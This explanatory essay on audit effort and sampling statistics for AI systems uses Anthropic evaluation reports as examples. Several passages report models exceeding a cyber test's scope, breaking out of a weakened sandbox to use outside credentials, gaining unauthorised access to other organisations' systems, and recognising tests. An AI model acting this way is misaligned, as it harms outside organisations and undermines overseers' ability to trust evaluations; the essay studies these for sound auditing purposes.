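An auditor who always goes to the largest single risk may never reach the small ones, which together may be larger. Suppose the example firm had 100 ordinary tools as well as the screening tool. With the numbers above, the ordinary tools would account for 100 of the 164 units of expected harm. Ten days of auditing would hardly reduce the expected harm from the ordinary tools, because the auditor would spend about six days on the screening tool and have less than 20 minutes for each of the others.

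Financial auditors can't ignore a hundred small errors just because each one is small. The American definition of detection risk, published in the Federal Register (2010), covers misstatements that could be material "individually or in combination with other misstatements". The AI Act has no equivalent rule for low-risk systems. It classes each system separately, so a company could run hundreds of them without anyone having to assess their combined effect.

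The best reply is to rank checks instead of systems. Suppose all 100 ordinary tools go through the same release procedure, and a day spent finding and fixing weaknesses in that procedure would halve the expected harm from every tool. That day would prevent 50 units of harm, compared with 32 for the first day on the screening tool. For the same reason, the auditor should look early at how the firm checks new versions of the supplier's model. Where tools have nothing in common, the auditor can examine a sample of them, as European regulators do with medium-risk medical devices.

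### Controls that nobody has tested

Under the audit risk model, clients with good controls need less auditing, so they have a reason to exaggerate their controls. If the example firm says that a recruiter reviews every rejection, an auditor who believes it might set control risk at 50% instead of 100%. With inherent risk at 100%, the permitted detection risk then doubles from 5% to 10%. But if the recruiter approves every rejection without reading it, the control does nothing, and the real audit risk is 10%.

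Financial auditors may not take a client's word that its controls work. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 8*, an earlier version of the current rule, an auditor who wants to rely on controls and set control risk below the maximum needs evidence from tests of those controls. Gomez and colleagues apply the same principle to frontier developers and distinguish a control's design from its operation. They cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had a documented risk register and incident-handling procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited in 2017.

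Testing a control takes time, which uses up some of the saving. If each day of direct testing halves the chance of missing a fault, proving that the recruiter catches half of the tool's errors saves the auditor one day of direct testing. If proving it takes two days, the auditor would do better to assume a control risk of 100% and spend the time testing the tool.

That calculation covers only the faults present on the day of the audit. If the supplier replaces the model a week later and the screening tool starts rejecting women, the auditor's earlier test with matched CVs won't have caught it, but a recruiter who reads the rejections carefully might notice. Testing such controls can be worth a longer audit when the system changes often.

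## How many checks it takes to find a fault

The audit risk model gives an auditor a target detection probability, but not the amount of work needed to reach it. When the work is checking many similar items, such as hiring decisions, purchase records or test runs, the auditor can calculate the number of checks using basic probability.

Suppose the example firm's screening tool mishandles a share *p* of applications, perhaps because it misreads CVs laid out in two columns. An auditor picks applications at random and examines each one closely enough to recognise the fault. A single check then has a 1 − *p* chance of turning up nothing. If the checks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them turn up nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one faulty decision is

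1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table shows how many checks bring that chance to 95%, and how long they take if the auditor spends ten minutes on each.

| Share of decisions that are faulty | Checks needed | Audit days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 299 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 62 |

A certifier following ISO/IEC 42006 would spend about 15 days on the whole firm. In that time, the auditor could do the checks in the first row, would struggle to finish those in the second, and could not do those in the third by hand. Software could do those if someone can write a program that recognises the fault, for example by comparing each CV's text with what the tool extracted from it.

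Being more certain of finding a fault takes fewer extra checks than looking for a much rarer one. At a 5% fault rate, raising the detection probability from 95% to 99% increases the number of checks from 59 to 90, whereas detecting a fault that is ten times rarer with the same probability takes about ten times as many checks. A buyer should therefore decide the rarest fault worth finding before deciding how sure to be of finding it.

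Each check multiplies the chance of missing a fault by the same factor, so "The case for risk" could assume that each day spent auditing a system halves that chance. If a check takes ten minutes, that assumption corresponds to a fault that appears in about 1.4% of decisions.

Some faults are so common that it takes hardly any testing to find them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test 43 times on the model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of those runs the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, 13 runs would have a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Estimating how common the behaviour is takes more runs, since nine out of 43 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

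### What a clean result proves

If an auditor makes *n* checks and finds nothing, the fault rate is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the fault rate is *p*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing.

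An auditor who checks 300 randomly sampled decisions without finding the fault can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the tool's decisions have it. This is more useful than saying "we found no problems", and it is quick to calculate.

By this rule, even a large audit can miss a fault that will occur many times in a widely used system. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports some kinds of unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (model responses) that it monitored, and no cases of the worst kinds. A tester would need at least 30,000 random completions for a 95% chance of seeing something that rare. If a developer monitored a million completions and found no cases of the worst kinds, the true rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 cases in a billion completions.

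### Auditors who overlook things

Fifty-nine checks are enough only if the auditor recognises every faulty item. If the auditor misses half of them, each check at a 5% fault rate has only a 2.5% chance of finding a fault, and the auditor needs 119 checks.

That works only if the misses are random. Suppose instead that the auditor always notices a misread CV but can never see gender bias, because no single rejection reveals it. This auditor also catches one kind of fault out of two, but will miss the bias whether they do 59 checks of the same sort, 119 or 10,000. To find it, the auditor needs another method, such as comparing matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender.

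An auditor can measure the first sort of miss by planting known faults among the items. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who catches all 59 planted faults very probably catches at least 95% of faults of that kind. This result doesn't apply to kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

In the audit risk model's two cases, the auditor could accept a detection risk of 10% for one company and 20% for the other. If the fault would show up in 5% of the items, the auditor needs 45 checks for the first company and 32 for the second. If a buyer wants the chance of a fault after a clean report to be no more than 5%, the auditor needs 58 and 36.

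If each check takes ten minutes, the second company's better controls save its auditor a little over two hours, before subtracting the time spent testing those controls.

### Does a larger population need a larger sample?

The formula does not depend on how many decisions the tool has made. That number matters only when the auditor checks a large share of the decisions, because each check then leaves noticeably fewer that could be faulty. If 5% of decisions are faulty, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding a fault needs to check 45 out of 100 decisions, 57 out of 1,000, and 59 out of 10,000 or 10 million.

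To find a fault that affects 5% of the staff, an auditor needs to sample 45 people out of 100, or 58 out of 2,000. This small increase supports the slow growth of audit days with headcount in the IAF's MD 5 table, provided the work is uniform.

An auditor looking for the same fault rate needs no larger a sample for a tool that ranks five million applicants than for one that ranks 10,000. But a 5% fault rate means 250,000 mishandled people in the first case and 500 in the second. The larger tool needs more checks because even a lower fault rate would be intolerable there, and lower rates take more checks to find.

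Sampling makes little sense when there are very few items. If one of the example firm's six systems is faulty, checking five of them at random leaves a one-in-six chance of missing it.

### The square-root rule

Certifiers use a sampling rule for clients with many sites, such as a bank with hundreds of branches. The MD 1 document (IAF, 2023) sets the minimum number of sites to visit at a first audit as the square root of the total, rounded up. The minimum for each yearly surveillance audit is 0.6 times the square root. For recertification it is the full square root again, or 0.8 times that if the management system has worked well. When a company has several tiers of offices, the rule applies to each tier. A first audit of a bank with four national offices, 27 regional offices and 1,700 branches must therefore include visits to at least two, six and 42 of them, respectively.

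The European rules on medium-risk medical devices use a fixed percentage instead, normally 15% of the products in each group. The table compares both methods with the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault, assuming that 5% of the sites or products are faulty and the auditor picks at random.

| Sites or products | Checks for a 95% chance | Square-root rule | Chance of finding a fault | 15% rule | Chance of finding a fault |
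|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 10 | 42% | 15 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 57 | 32 | 81% | 150 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 100 | over 99% | 1,500 | over 99% |

Both rules sample too few items from a modest population and more than necessary from a huge one. The percentage rule starts to oversample at a smaller population size than the other rule. At the reduced rate of 5% that European regulators currently allow, the chance of catching a fault among 100 devices falls to 23%.

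Under the square-root rule, a company with 100 sites gets ten visits, which have a 95% chance of finding a fault only if about a quarter of the sites are faulty. If 5% of sites are faulty, the rule gives the same chance only when the company has about 3,400 sites. The detection probability would stay roughly steady if the number of faulty sites also grew with the square root of the total, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

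MD 1 gives no detection probability. Its stated aim is adequate confidence from an audit that is "practical and feasible in economic and operative terms". Several of its other provisions make the rule better than the table suggests, though:

- Certifiers may sample only among sites that do very similar work. Where sites differ, they must visit all of them at the first audit and at recertification, and 30% at each surveillance audit.
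- At least a quarter of the sample must be random, but the certifier picks the rest with an eye to complaints, earlier findings, size and other differences between sites. Picking well beats picking at random.
- The certifier also audits the head office that runs the management system, every year.
- When a nonconformity turns up at one site, the client must investigate whether it affects the others, and the certifier must sample more until it is satisfied that the client has regained control.

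The last provision matters most because it means the auditors need to find only one faulty site, which is what the formula measures. The provision is little help to a client with 100 sites if the auditors probably won't find even one faulty site.

The rounding makes small numbers of sites less of a problem. For a client with two sites, European Accreditation (2023) confirmed that the certifier must visit both at the first audit and at recertification, and one at each surveillance audit.

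The number of sites also has a large effect on audit time. Under IAF's *Guidance on the Determination of Audit Time for Integrated Audit* (2022), the certifier decides how many sites to sample and then calculates the audit time for each. For an ISO 9001 audit, a chain of 100 branches with 40 staff each would get ten four-day visits, or 40 days plus time for the head office. MD 1 allows reductions of up to half per sampled site, which could reduce the 40 days to 20. An audit of the same 4,000 people in one building would take between 16 and 22 days before adjustments.

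So certifiers have a reason to count fewer sites. European Accreditation's *Question 42.6 IAF MD 1, Sampling and audit time calculation* describes a method one certifier devised, which merges small sites before taking the square root. In the example, the client had 26 sites with five employees each, and the rule would require visits to six of them. Merging the sites in pairs would reduce this to four visits, each to a unit twice the size.

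### Six tools on one model

The formulas assume that faults in different items are independent. That is a poor assumption for the example firm's six systems, which all run on the same supplier's model. If the model handles dates badly, the screening tool and the contract summariser may both get dates wrong.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if a fault in one system has no bearing on the others and 1 if all the systems always have the same faults. With *n* systems and a correlation of *r*, the number of independent checks that they are worth is about

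*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

At a correlation of 0.8, six systems are equivalent to 6 ÷ 5, or 1.2, independent checks. Sixty systems would add little, because the total can never exceed 1.25 at that correlation. The 0.8 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the correlation for the firm. The correlation will be high for faults in the model and low for faults in the instructions the firm wrote for each tool.

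When six tools are built on the same supplier's model, an auditor can do less testing for the faults they share. Once the auditor has thoroughly tested how one tool handles dates, repeating the test on the other five adds little, and the time is better spent on what is different about each. But six clean results are not six independent pieces of evidence that the supplier's model is sound. If the auditors of a thousand firms all run the same check on tools built on that model, they may all miss the same fault.

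The same correction applies inside a single test, and AI testers can easily forget it because runs are cheap. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 CVs from ten templates, 100 from each, and the tool's errors on CVs from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 results give only about as much information as 20 independent ones. The tester would learn much more by adding 40 new templates than by generating another 9,000 CVs from the same ten, which would add almost nothing.

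### Telling two models apart

Audits often compare two rates. The example firm may want to know whether its supplier's new model is safer than the old one, or whether the screening tool treats men and women differently. The effort needed depends mostly on the size of the difference between the two rates.

Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and recorded how often each one used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

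How many scenarios does it take to tell such models apart? Testers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). With true rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, each model then needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

scenarios, where 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%.

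| Rates to tell apart | Scenarios per model |
|---|---|
| 39% and 3.3% | 17 |
| 3.3% and half of that | about 1,400 |
| 3.3% and 3.1% | about 120,000 |

The formula is rough for samples as small as 17, so a careful tester would run a few more scenarios. That would still take only an afternoon, and it would show that Opus 5.5 breaks out of this sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. Ranking Opus 5.5 against Mythos 5.2 would take about 7,000 times as many scenarios, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between their rates. Those rates are 3.3% and 3.1%, a difference of two breakouts per thousand scenarios. Hardly any buyer needs to know which model is better by that margin, and unless Anthropic ran hundreds of thousands of scenarios, it is sensible to treat the two as tied.

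Suppose the screening tool shortlists 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. An auditor who compares separate groups of men and women needs about 385 applicants in each group to detect this gap of ten percentage points. To detect a gap of two points, the auditor needs about 9,800 in each group.

Matched CVs reduce these numbers, because differences in experience and education can't obscure the comparison. If only the man's CV succeeds in 12% of pairs and only the woman's in 2%, the gap is again ten points, but about 108 pairs are enough to detect it. Matching therefore cuts the number of CVs from 770 to 216. Nobody could have predicted this reduction from a formula based on headcount or the number of systems.

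### Failures too rare to test for

For very rare and severe failures, the rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made the classic argument for this in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A common target for critical aircraft systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the software for three billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take 340 years.

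Butler and Finelli also examined a popular way to avoid this problem, in which several teams write the program separately and the versions vote. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would rarely fail together if their failures were independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and proving independence at such low failure rates would take an impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to a firm that has one AI model check another's work and multiplies the two error rates, because the models may have been trained on much the same text.

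In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. They calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate of driverless cars to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

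By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, Fortune reported in November. The distance that in 2016 seemed to prove nobody could test such cars adequately before selling them was therefore attainable, but Waymo covered it by carrying passengers, not in testing beforehand. The total also only just matches the distance required for a record with no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The miles also come from many successive versions of the software, and the roads where Waymo operates aren't the same mix as those covered by the national death rate.

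Waymo has much more evidence about injuries than deaths, because injuries are far more common. Its analysis found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Counting a common, milder harm instead of a rare, severe one is often the only practical choice, but it works only if the two have the same causes. A car that avoids most minor collisions at junctions may still have a rare flaw that appears only at high speed.

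Most AI systems change in much less time than a car's software takes to cover 270 million miles. If the example firm's supplier replaces its model every few months, evidence about a one-in-a-million failure will be out of date before anyone has finished collecting it.

### What a random sample assumes

The calculations above hold only if the items the auditor checks are typical of the items that matter. They may not be typical if a branch knows the auditors are coming, because it can tidy its files first. Under MD 1, the certifier may tell the head office at fairly short notice which branches it will visit, but it must leave enough time to prepare, so its findings come from branches that expect an audit.

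AI models can now sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this can affect what they do. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 included a review of the model's internal states for signs of such recognition. In 43% of the transcripts, the reviewers linked it to a concrete choice the model made, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can work out the fault rate in use from the fault rate in tests. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested.

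Random sampling also takes more checks than necessary if the auditor knows which items are more likely to be faulty. Suppose 2% of the screening tool's decisions are faulty, but 20% of the decisions that applicants complained about are. The auditor needs 149 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a fault, but only 14 if they all come from the complaints. However, 14 clean complaint files would provide very little evidence about the other decisions, because the rule of three applies only to the group that the auditor sampled from. Combining random and targeted checks, as MD 1 does, gives some protection against a bad guess about where to look.

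For very rare events, a targeted search may be the only kind that works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million transcripts that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and the company's model Claude then reviewed those. The search found four incidents. Someone reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 250 million for a 95% chance of finding even one, which would take more than half a million audit days at a minute per transcript.

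But a targeted search can find incidents only in the transcripts it covers. An earlier scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed its models could have reached the internet, and it found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The larger search found all four again, which is somewhat reassuring, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

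All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are another example of shared faults. One person could have found the cause without reading any transcripts, by checking whether that partner's test machines were cut off from the internet.

That check would be part of a structural argument, which gives a reason why a failure can't happen instead of counting how often it does. If the example firm worries that its screening tool might email applicants' files to a stranger, it could run the tool 3,000 times and conclude that this happens in fewer than one case in 1,000. Or it could remove the tool's ability to send email. An auditor can confirm in an hour that the tool has no such permission and no other way to send files out, and that conclusion covers even requests no tester would have thought of.

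A structural argument is most likely to fail in its premises. In the four incidents, the models were supposed to be running in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. So the auditor should use the time saved on sampling to test the premises, for example by trying to send a file out from the tool's own account, and repeat the test whenever the firm changes the tool's permissions.

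## Whether longer audits of organisations find more

In the sampling formulas, every extra check raises the chance of finding a fault, but auditors of organisations don't always spend extra time on new checks. They may hold another interview that confirms the last one, or look harder in places where the fault isn't. Whether longer audits find more therefore has to be tested, and most of the evidence comes from financial auditing, because a few countries record how many hours auditors work.

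### Audit hours in Greece

In *Audit effort and earnings management*, Caramanis and Lennox (2008) analysed the hours auditors spent on 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002. Such records don't include the errors auditors miss, so the researchers looked for signs that managers had inflated profits.

Their measure was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a year's profit that hasn't yet moved as cash, such as a sale that the customer will pay for in January. Managers have to estimate some of them, and can use that freedom to improve a bad year. Researchers therefore predict what a company's accruals should be and treat the remainder as suspicious. A widely used version of the model is

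accruals = *a* + *b* × (growth in sales − growth in unpaid invoices) + *c* × (plant and equipment) + *e*,

with everything divided by the company's assets at the start of the year. The remainder, *e*, is the abnormal part.

Where auditors had worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to nudge their profit up to zero or just above it. Caramanis and Lennox found the same pattern after allowing for the possibility that earnings management also affects audit hours.

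This is fairly good evidence that time matters in financial audits, but it doesn't quite show that longer audits find more. A company can have a large *e* because it had an unusual but honest year. Managers who expect a thorough audit may also not try to inflate profits at all, in which case the audit hours work by deterrence. That would be good enough for an investor, but it wouldn't help the example firm much, because the prospect of an audit can't deter a bias in the screening tool that nobody there knows about.

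Auditors in Italy worked longer hours after the country adopted international accounting standards. According to *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours*, longer hours were associated with smaller abnormal accruals before the change, but less strongly afterwards.

### How the same audits can support opposite conclusions

Auditors spend longer where they expect problems, as the audit risk model prescribes, so a simple comparison of long and short audits is nearly useless for judging whether extra time finds more.

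Suppose a certifier has 200 clients. It spends five days auditing each of the 100 it considers safe and ten days auditing each of the 100 it considers risky. Suppose too that a five-day audit has a 50% chance of finding a fault and a ten-day audit has a 75% chance.

| | Safe clients | Risky clients |
|---|---|---|
| Audit days for each client | 5 | 10 |
| Clients with a fault | 10 | 40 |
| Faults found | 5 | 30 |
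| Faults missed | 5 | 10 |

Auditing the risky clients for ten days each instead of five raised the number of faults found by half, from 20 to 30. A researcher who simply compares long audits with short ones will misjudge this effect, because the risky clients received the long audits. The researcher will conclude that doubling the days finds six times as many faults if they count the faults found, or that long audits are worse if they count the faults that surface later, since the long audits missed twice as many.

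The second mistake has appeared in research on restatements, which are corrections to accounts that a company has already published. A restatement of audited accounts reveals an error the auditors missed, so more audit effort should mean fewer restatements. Researchers often failed to find this. In *Relation between Audit Effort and Financial Report Misstatements*, Lobo and Zhao (2013) attribute this to the extra work auditors do for risky clients, which makes effort look less useful than it is. They also point out that earlier researchers had combined annual accounts with quarterly ones, which are not audited, so audit effort could not have prevented errors in them. After addressing both problems, they found that more effort went with fewer restatements. However, they measured effort by auditors' fees, which include a charge for risk as well as for work.

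Findings can also lengthen an audit. An auditor who discovers a misstatement has to find out how far it extends, and then treats the client as riskier. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* describes how this undermines a common way of comparing companies with similar risk, which is to record whether each one restated the previous year's accounts. If two companies made the same errors but only one company's errors were discovered, only that company will count as risky, and it will also have paid for more audit work because of the discovery.

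Certification has the same problem. When a certifier has to repeat stage 2 because of an uncorrected major nonconformity, the client's records will show a long audit with a serious finding, but the finding made the audit long.

### South Korea's standard audit hours

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by studying a rule that changes audit time for reasons unrelated to any particular client. South Korea introduced such a rule after a huge accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering was exposed in 2015. Since the 2019 business year, the country's institute of accountants has set a standard number of audit hours for each company above a certain size.

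Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* describes the calculation. The institute sorts companies into 11 groups by size and stock-market listing, and works out a basic time from size and industry. It then adjusts that time for factors such as the number of subsidiaries, the share of high-risk accounts, a current loss or a new auditor. The method closely resembles the IAF's MD 5, but uses a company's assets instead of its headcount. A company whose audit hours fall far short of the standard may lose the right to choose its own auditor.

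The standard doesn't apply to companies with assets below 20 billion won. In the first year, audit hours could rise by at most 30% for most other companies and 50% for the largest.

A study by the Korean Accounting Association found that the average audit grew from 1,527 hours in 2014–2018 to 2,050 hours in 2019–2021, an increase of 34%. Fees rose by 65% because auditors also charged more per hour.

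It is harder to tell whether the accounts got better. Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, used 3,928 sets of annual accounts to compare listed companies in 2018, the last year before the standard, with 2019. They measured the size of abnormal accruals in either direction, which averaged 7.7% of assets over the two years. After adjusting for company size, debt, profit and other differences, this figure was 1.1 percentage points lower in 2019, a fall of about a seventh of the average.

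Kim and Jeong could not separate the effect of the standard hours from the effects of other changes in 2019, because they had only two years of data and no group of unaffected companies. The same reform brought heavier penalties for accounting fraud, and the largest companies now needed a full audit of their internal controls instead of a lighter review.

They also tested whether companies with a bigger increase in hours improved more, after removing every company whose abnormal accruals had grown. Among the 952 companies left out of 1,936, a rise of ten percentage points in hours went with a further fall in abnormal accruals of about 0.45% of assets. But a company whose audit doubled in length and whose accounts got worse couldn't count against the theory, because it had been removed. The number of companies removed is more informative than the result, since it shows that 984, slightly more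 than half, got worse on this measure in the year the standard arrived. Even among those that improved, the average increase in hours would account for only about 8% of the average improvement.

Yoon and Chung (2025), in *Regulatory reinforcement, audit effort, and market perceptions of restatements*, studied a longer period, 2016 to 2022, and 12,970 sets of annual accounts. After the reform, restatements became more frequent and more severe. Yoon and Chung see this as a good sign, because auditors who work longer uncover more old errors. Investors seem to have agreed. Before the reform, they put less weight on a company's reported earnings after a restatement, but this reaction weakened after the reform, especially where audit effort was high.

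Yoon and Chung estimate that longer hours account for 44% of the rise in restatements. They multiply the reform's effect on hours (0.313) by the effect of hours on their restatement score (0.092) to get 0.029, out of a total rise of 0.065. The same method attributes 91% of the rise to higher total fees and 40% to higher fees per hour. The share for total fees overlaps with the other two, because the total fee is the hours multiplied by the hourly rate. Total fees explain much more of the rise than hours do, which suggests that the method partly picks up the auditors' view of the client's risk. Some of the 44% may also reflect restatements adding hours, because correcting an old error takes time.

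The standard was only one reason the hours rose. *Assessing audit effort in response to exogenous shocks* (2024) examines two other influences on Korean audits in those years, stricter internal-control rules and the COVID-19 pandemic, which began at almost the same time.

### Did the extra hours find anything?

Abnormal accruals and restatements are indirect measures of audit quality. The Korean Accounting Association also looked at whether the audit changed the company's net income by more than 5%, which is closer to what an auditor finds. Longer audits were more likely to lead to such a correction, but this link weakened after 2019, which the association took as a sign that extra hours were helping less than before. But the link between audit hours and abnormal accruals grew stronger. The association suggested that the extra hours brought by the standard contribute to better audits, but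 it did not establish a clear causal link. South Korea's financial regulator had commissioned the research, and Asia Business Daily summed up the result as no clear improvement in audit quality.

Another possible explanation for the weaker link is that auditors' reasons for staying longer changed. Before 2019, they stayed longer mostly when something looked wrong, so long audits and large corrections went together. Afterwards, many stayed longer because a formula required it. That change would have weakened the link even if an hour of auditing was as useful as before. If this explanation is right, the older figures overstated the value of extra time.

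Companies complain that auditors treat the standard as a compulsory minimum. Jeong Do-jin, a business professor at Chung-Ang University, told Asia Business Daily that a guaranteed minimum also removes auditors' incentive to compete on quality. *Assessing the Appropriateness of the Standard Audit Hour Model* sets out to test the formula against the hours auditors actually work, in response to doubts about its complexity and the logic of its adjustments.

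South Korea may soon provide evidence on what happens when audits get shorter. The institute reset the standard for three years from 2025, with lower hours for companies that have good governance or use digital audit technology, Asia Business Daily reported. Audit fees for listed companies have since begun to fall, and the regulator has promised "zero tolerance" of any decline in quality, according to the same newspaper's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies*. If large numbers of audits now get shorter, researchers can check whether the accounts get worse, though they will have to allow for the good governance of the companies that get the cuts.

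### Do the returns diminish?

If each day halves the chance of missing a fault, as assumed in "The case for risk", auditors find far more on the first day than on the tenth. Korean data from before the reform are consistent with this. Between 2011 and 2014, the institute published average audit hours by industry and size, purely as guidance. A 2017 study of these averages by Shin and Jeong, as summarised by Kim and Jeong, found that more hours were associated with clearly smaller abnormal accruals in companies audited for less than the average, but with no significant difference in companies already above it.

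More audit time may still help beyond a sensible standard, even though its effect was not significant. Companies with above-average audit time include those where auditors found problems and stayed to deal with them, and their accounts may look no better than those of other companies because they started out worse. The effect of extra time could also be too small to have been detected.

Shin and Jeong also found that auditors who had been working more hours than average cut their hours every year, moving towards the average. A table of audit days meant to stop auditors doing too little may also lead the careful ones to do less.

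The Korean results can't be applied directly to certification. The average audit there rose from 191 days to 256, counting eight hours as a day, while the example firm's certification audit takes about 15 days. Extra days could add little to a 200-day audit and still add a lot to a 15-day one, although a listed company's accounts also contain much more to check.

The timing of audit work may matter too. In Kim and Jeong's sample of improving companies, extra hours were associated with about three times as much improvement where auditors had also shifted a larger share of their time to quarterly or half-yearly reviews. The sample is again lopsided, but *How hours allocated to year-round auditing procedures affect audit quality* also reports that spreading the work over the year made audits more efficient, except at high-risk firms. An AI system changes more often than a set of accounting policies,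 so the example firm might get more from three five-day visits than from one 15-day visit.

### Inspectors late in the day

Food inspectors usually visit several kitchens a day, and the order of the visits probably has little to do with how clean the next kitchen is, which makes their schedules useful for research. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections, including 5,328 that came first in an inspector's day and 3,618 that came second.

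Inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent on inspections that day, and fewer when a visit might make them finish later than usual. After inspecting a kitchen with poor or worsening results, they cited more violations at the next one.

Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the schedule effects disappeared and the carry-over effect doubled. A manager could try to remove the schedule effects by sending inspectors to fewer places or letting them finish the next morning. It is less clear how to double the carry-over effect, so the 11% is best read as an indication of how much inspectors leave out, not as the gain from a particular policy.

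The study examines the effect of the inspector's schedule, not the length of a visit, so it can't show how many more violations a two-hour inspection would find than a one-hour one. The citations also don't show whether tired inspectors overlook problems or notice them but don't cite them. In either case, an hour at the end of a long day seems less useful than an hour in the morning. That supports MD 5's rule that a certifier may not reduce the number of audit days by planning longer ones. It also suggests that a certifier should be wary of leaving the riskiest system until late on the last afternoon, when the auditors may be in a hurry to leave.

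### Certification audits

No published study appears to relate audit days to the number of nonconformities found in ISO certification. A study for ISO/IEC 42001 is even less likely to exist, because the rules on audit time for that standard date from July 2025 and no client has yet completed a three-year certification cycle under them. A certifier that quotes the example firm 15 days has no evidence that a 15-day audit would find more nonconformities than a ten-day one, or of how many more it would find.

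Research on certification auditors gives some reason to doubt that the number of audit days alone would predict findings. *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* draws on interviews with managers at certification bodies. The managers interpreted this international guideline for auditing management systems differently, so their audit documents differed. Six-day audits from two certifiers may therefore involve different work.

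Kuceja, in a thesis on ISO 9001, recorded audits of small companies and analysed the transcripts. The auditors arrived with a detailed idea of what they would find, whatever the company's business. Auditors like that would probably use an extra day to find more of what they expected. The thesis covers only a few cases under the 2008 edition of the standard, so it can't show how common such fixed expectations are. They would matter a good deal in AI audits, where an auditor used to factories might look for missing signatures and never ask how the firm chose the data for its bias test.

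### New York City's hiring law

The closest thing to a direct comparison in AI comes from New York City. Employers there that use an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have the tool independently audited for bias every year and post a summary. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced this law between July 2023 and June 2025.

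The city identified one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These figures count potential violations, and one company could account for several, though people sometimes retell the result as one bad company against 17.

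According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The city and the state were checking whether other people's tests of the hiring tools met the law, not testing the tools themselves.

If all 17 potential violations are real and include the one that the city found, the city's detection probability was at most one in 17, or 6%. The city told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to investigate all of the potential violations, so some may be false alarms. If only half are real, the city still found no more than about one in eight.

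Neither account gives the hours that the state or the city worked, so it is unclear whether the state found more because it spent longer. The city blamed limited resources, but a shortage of time seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. Over the two years, spending an hour on each of the 32 companies would have taken four working days in total, and spending a day on each would have taken 32.

Method looks like a better explanation than time spent. The city had a formal workbook for these investigations but didn't use it, and it didn't ask its own technology office for help in judging possible violations. A reviewer without the workbook may never think to ask whether the auditor was independent of the company that made the tool, even after another hour reading the same summary. Still, going through a workbook takes longer than skimming a web page, so the state's reviewers may well have spent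 more time too. The comparison shows that a second look by a different method can find far more, but not what the city would have found by using its old method for longer.

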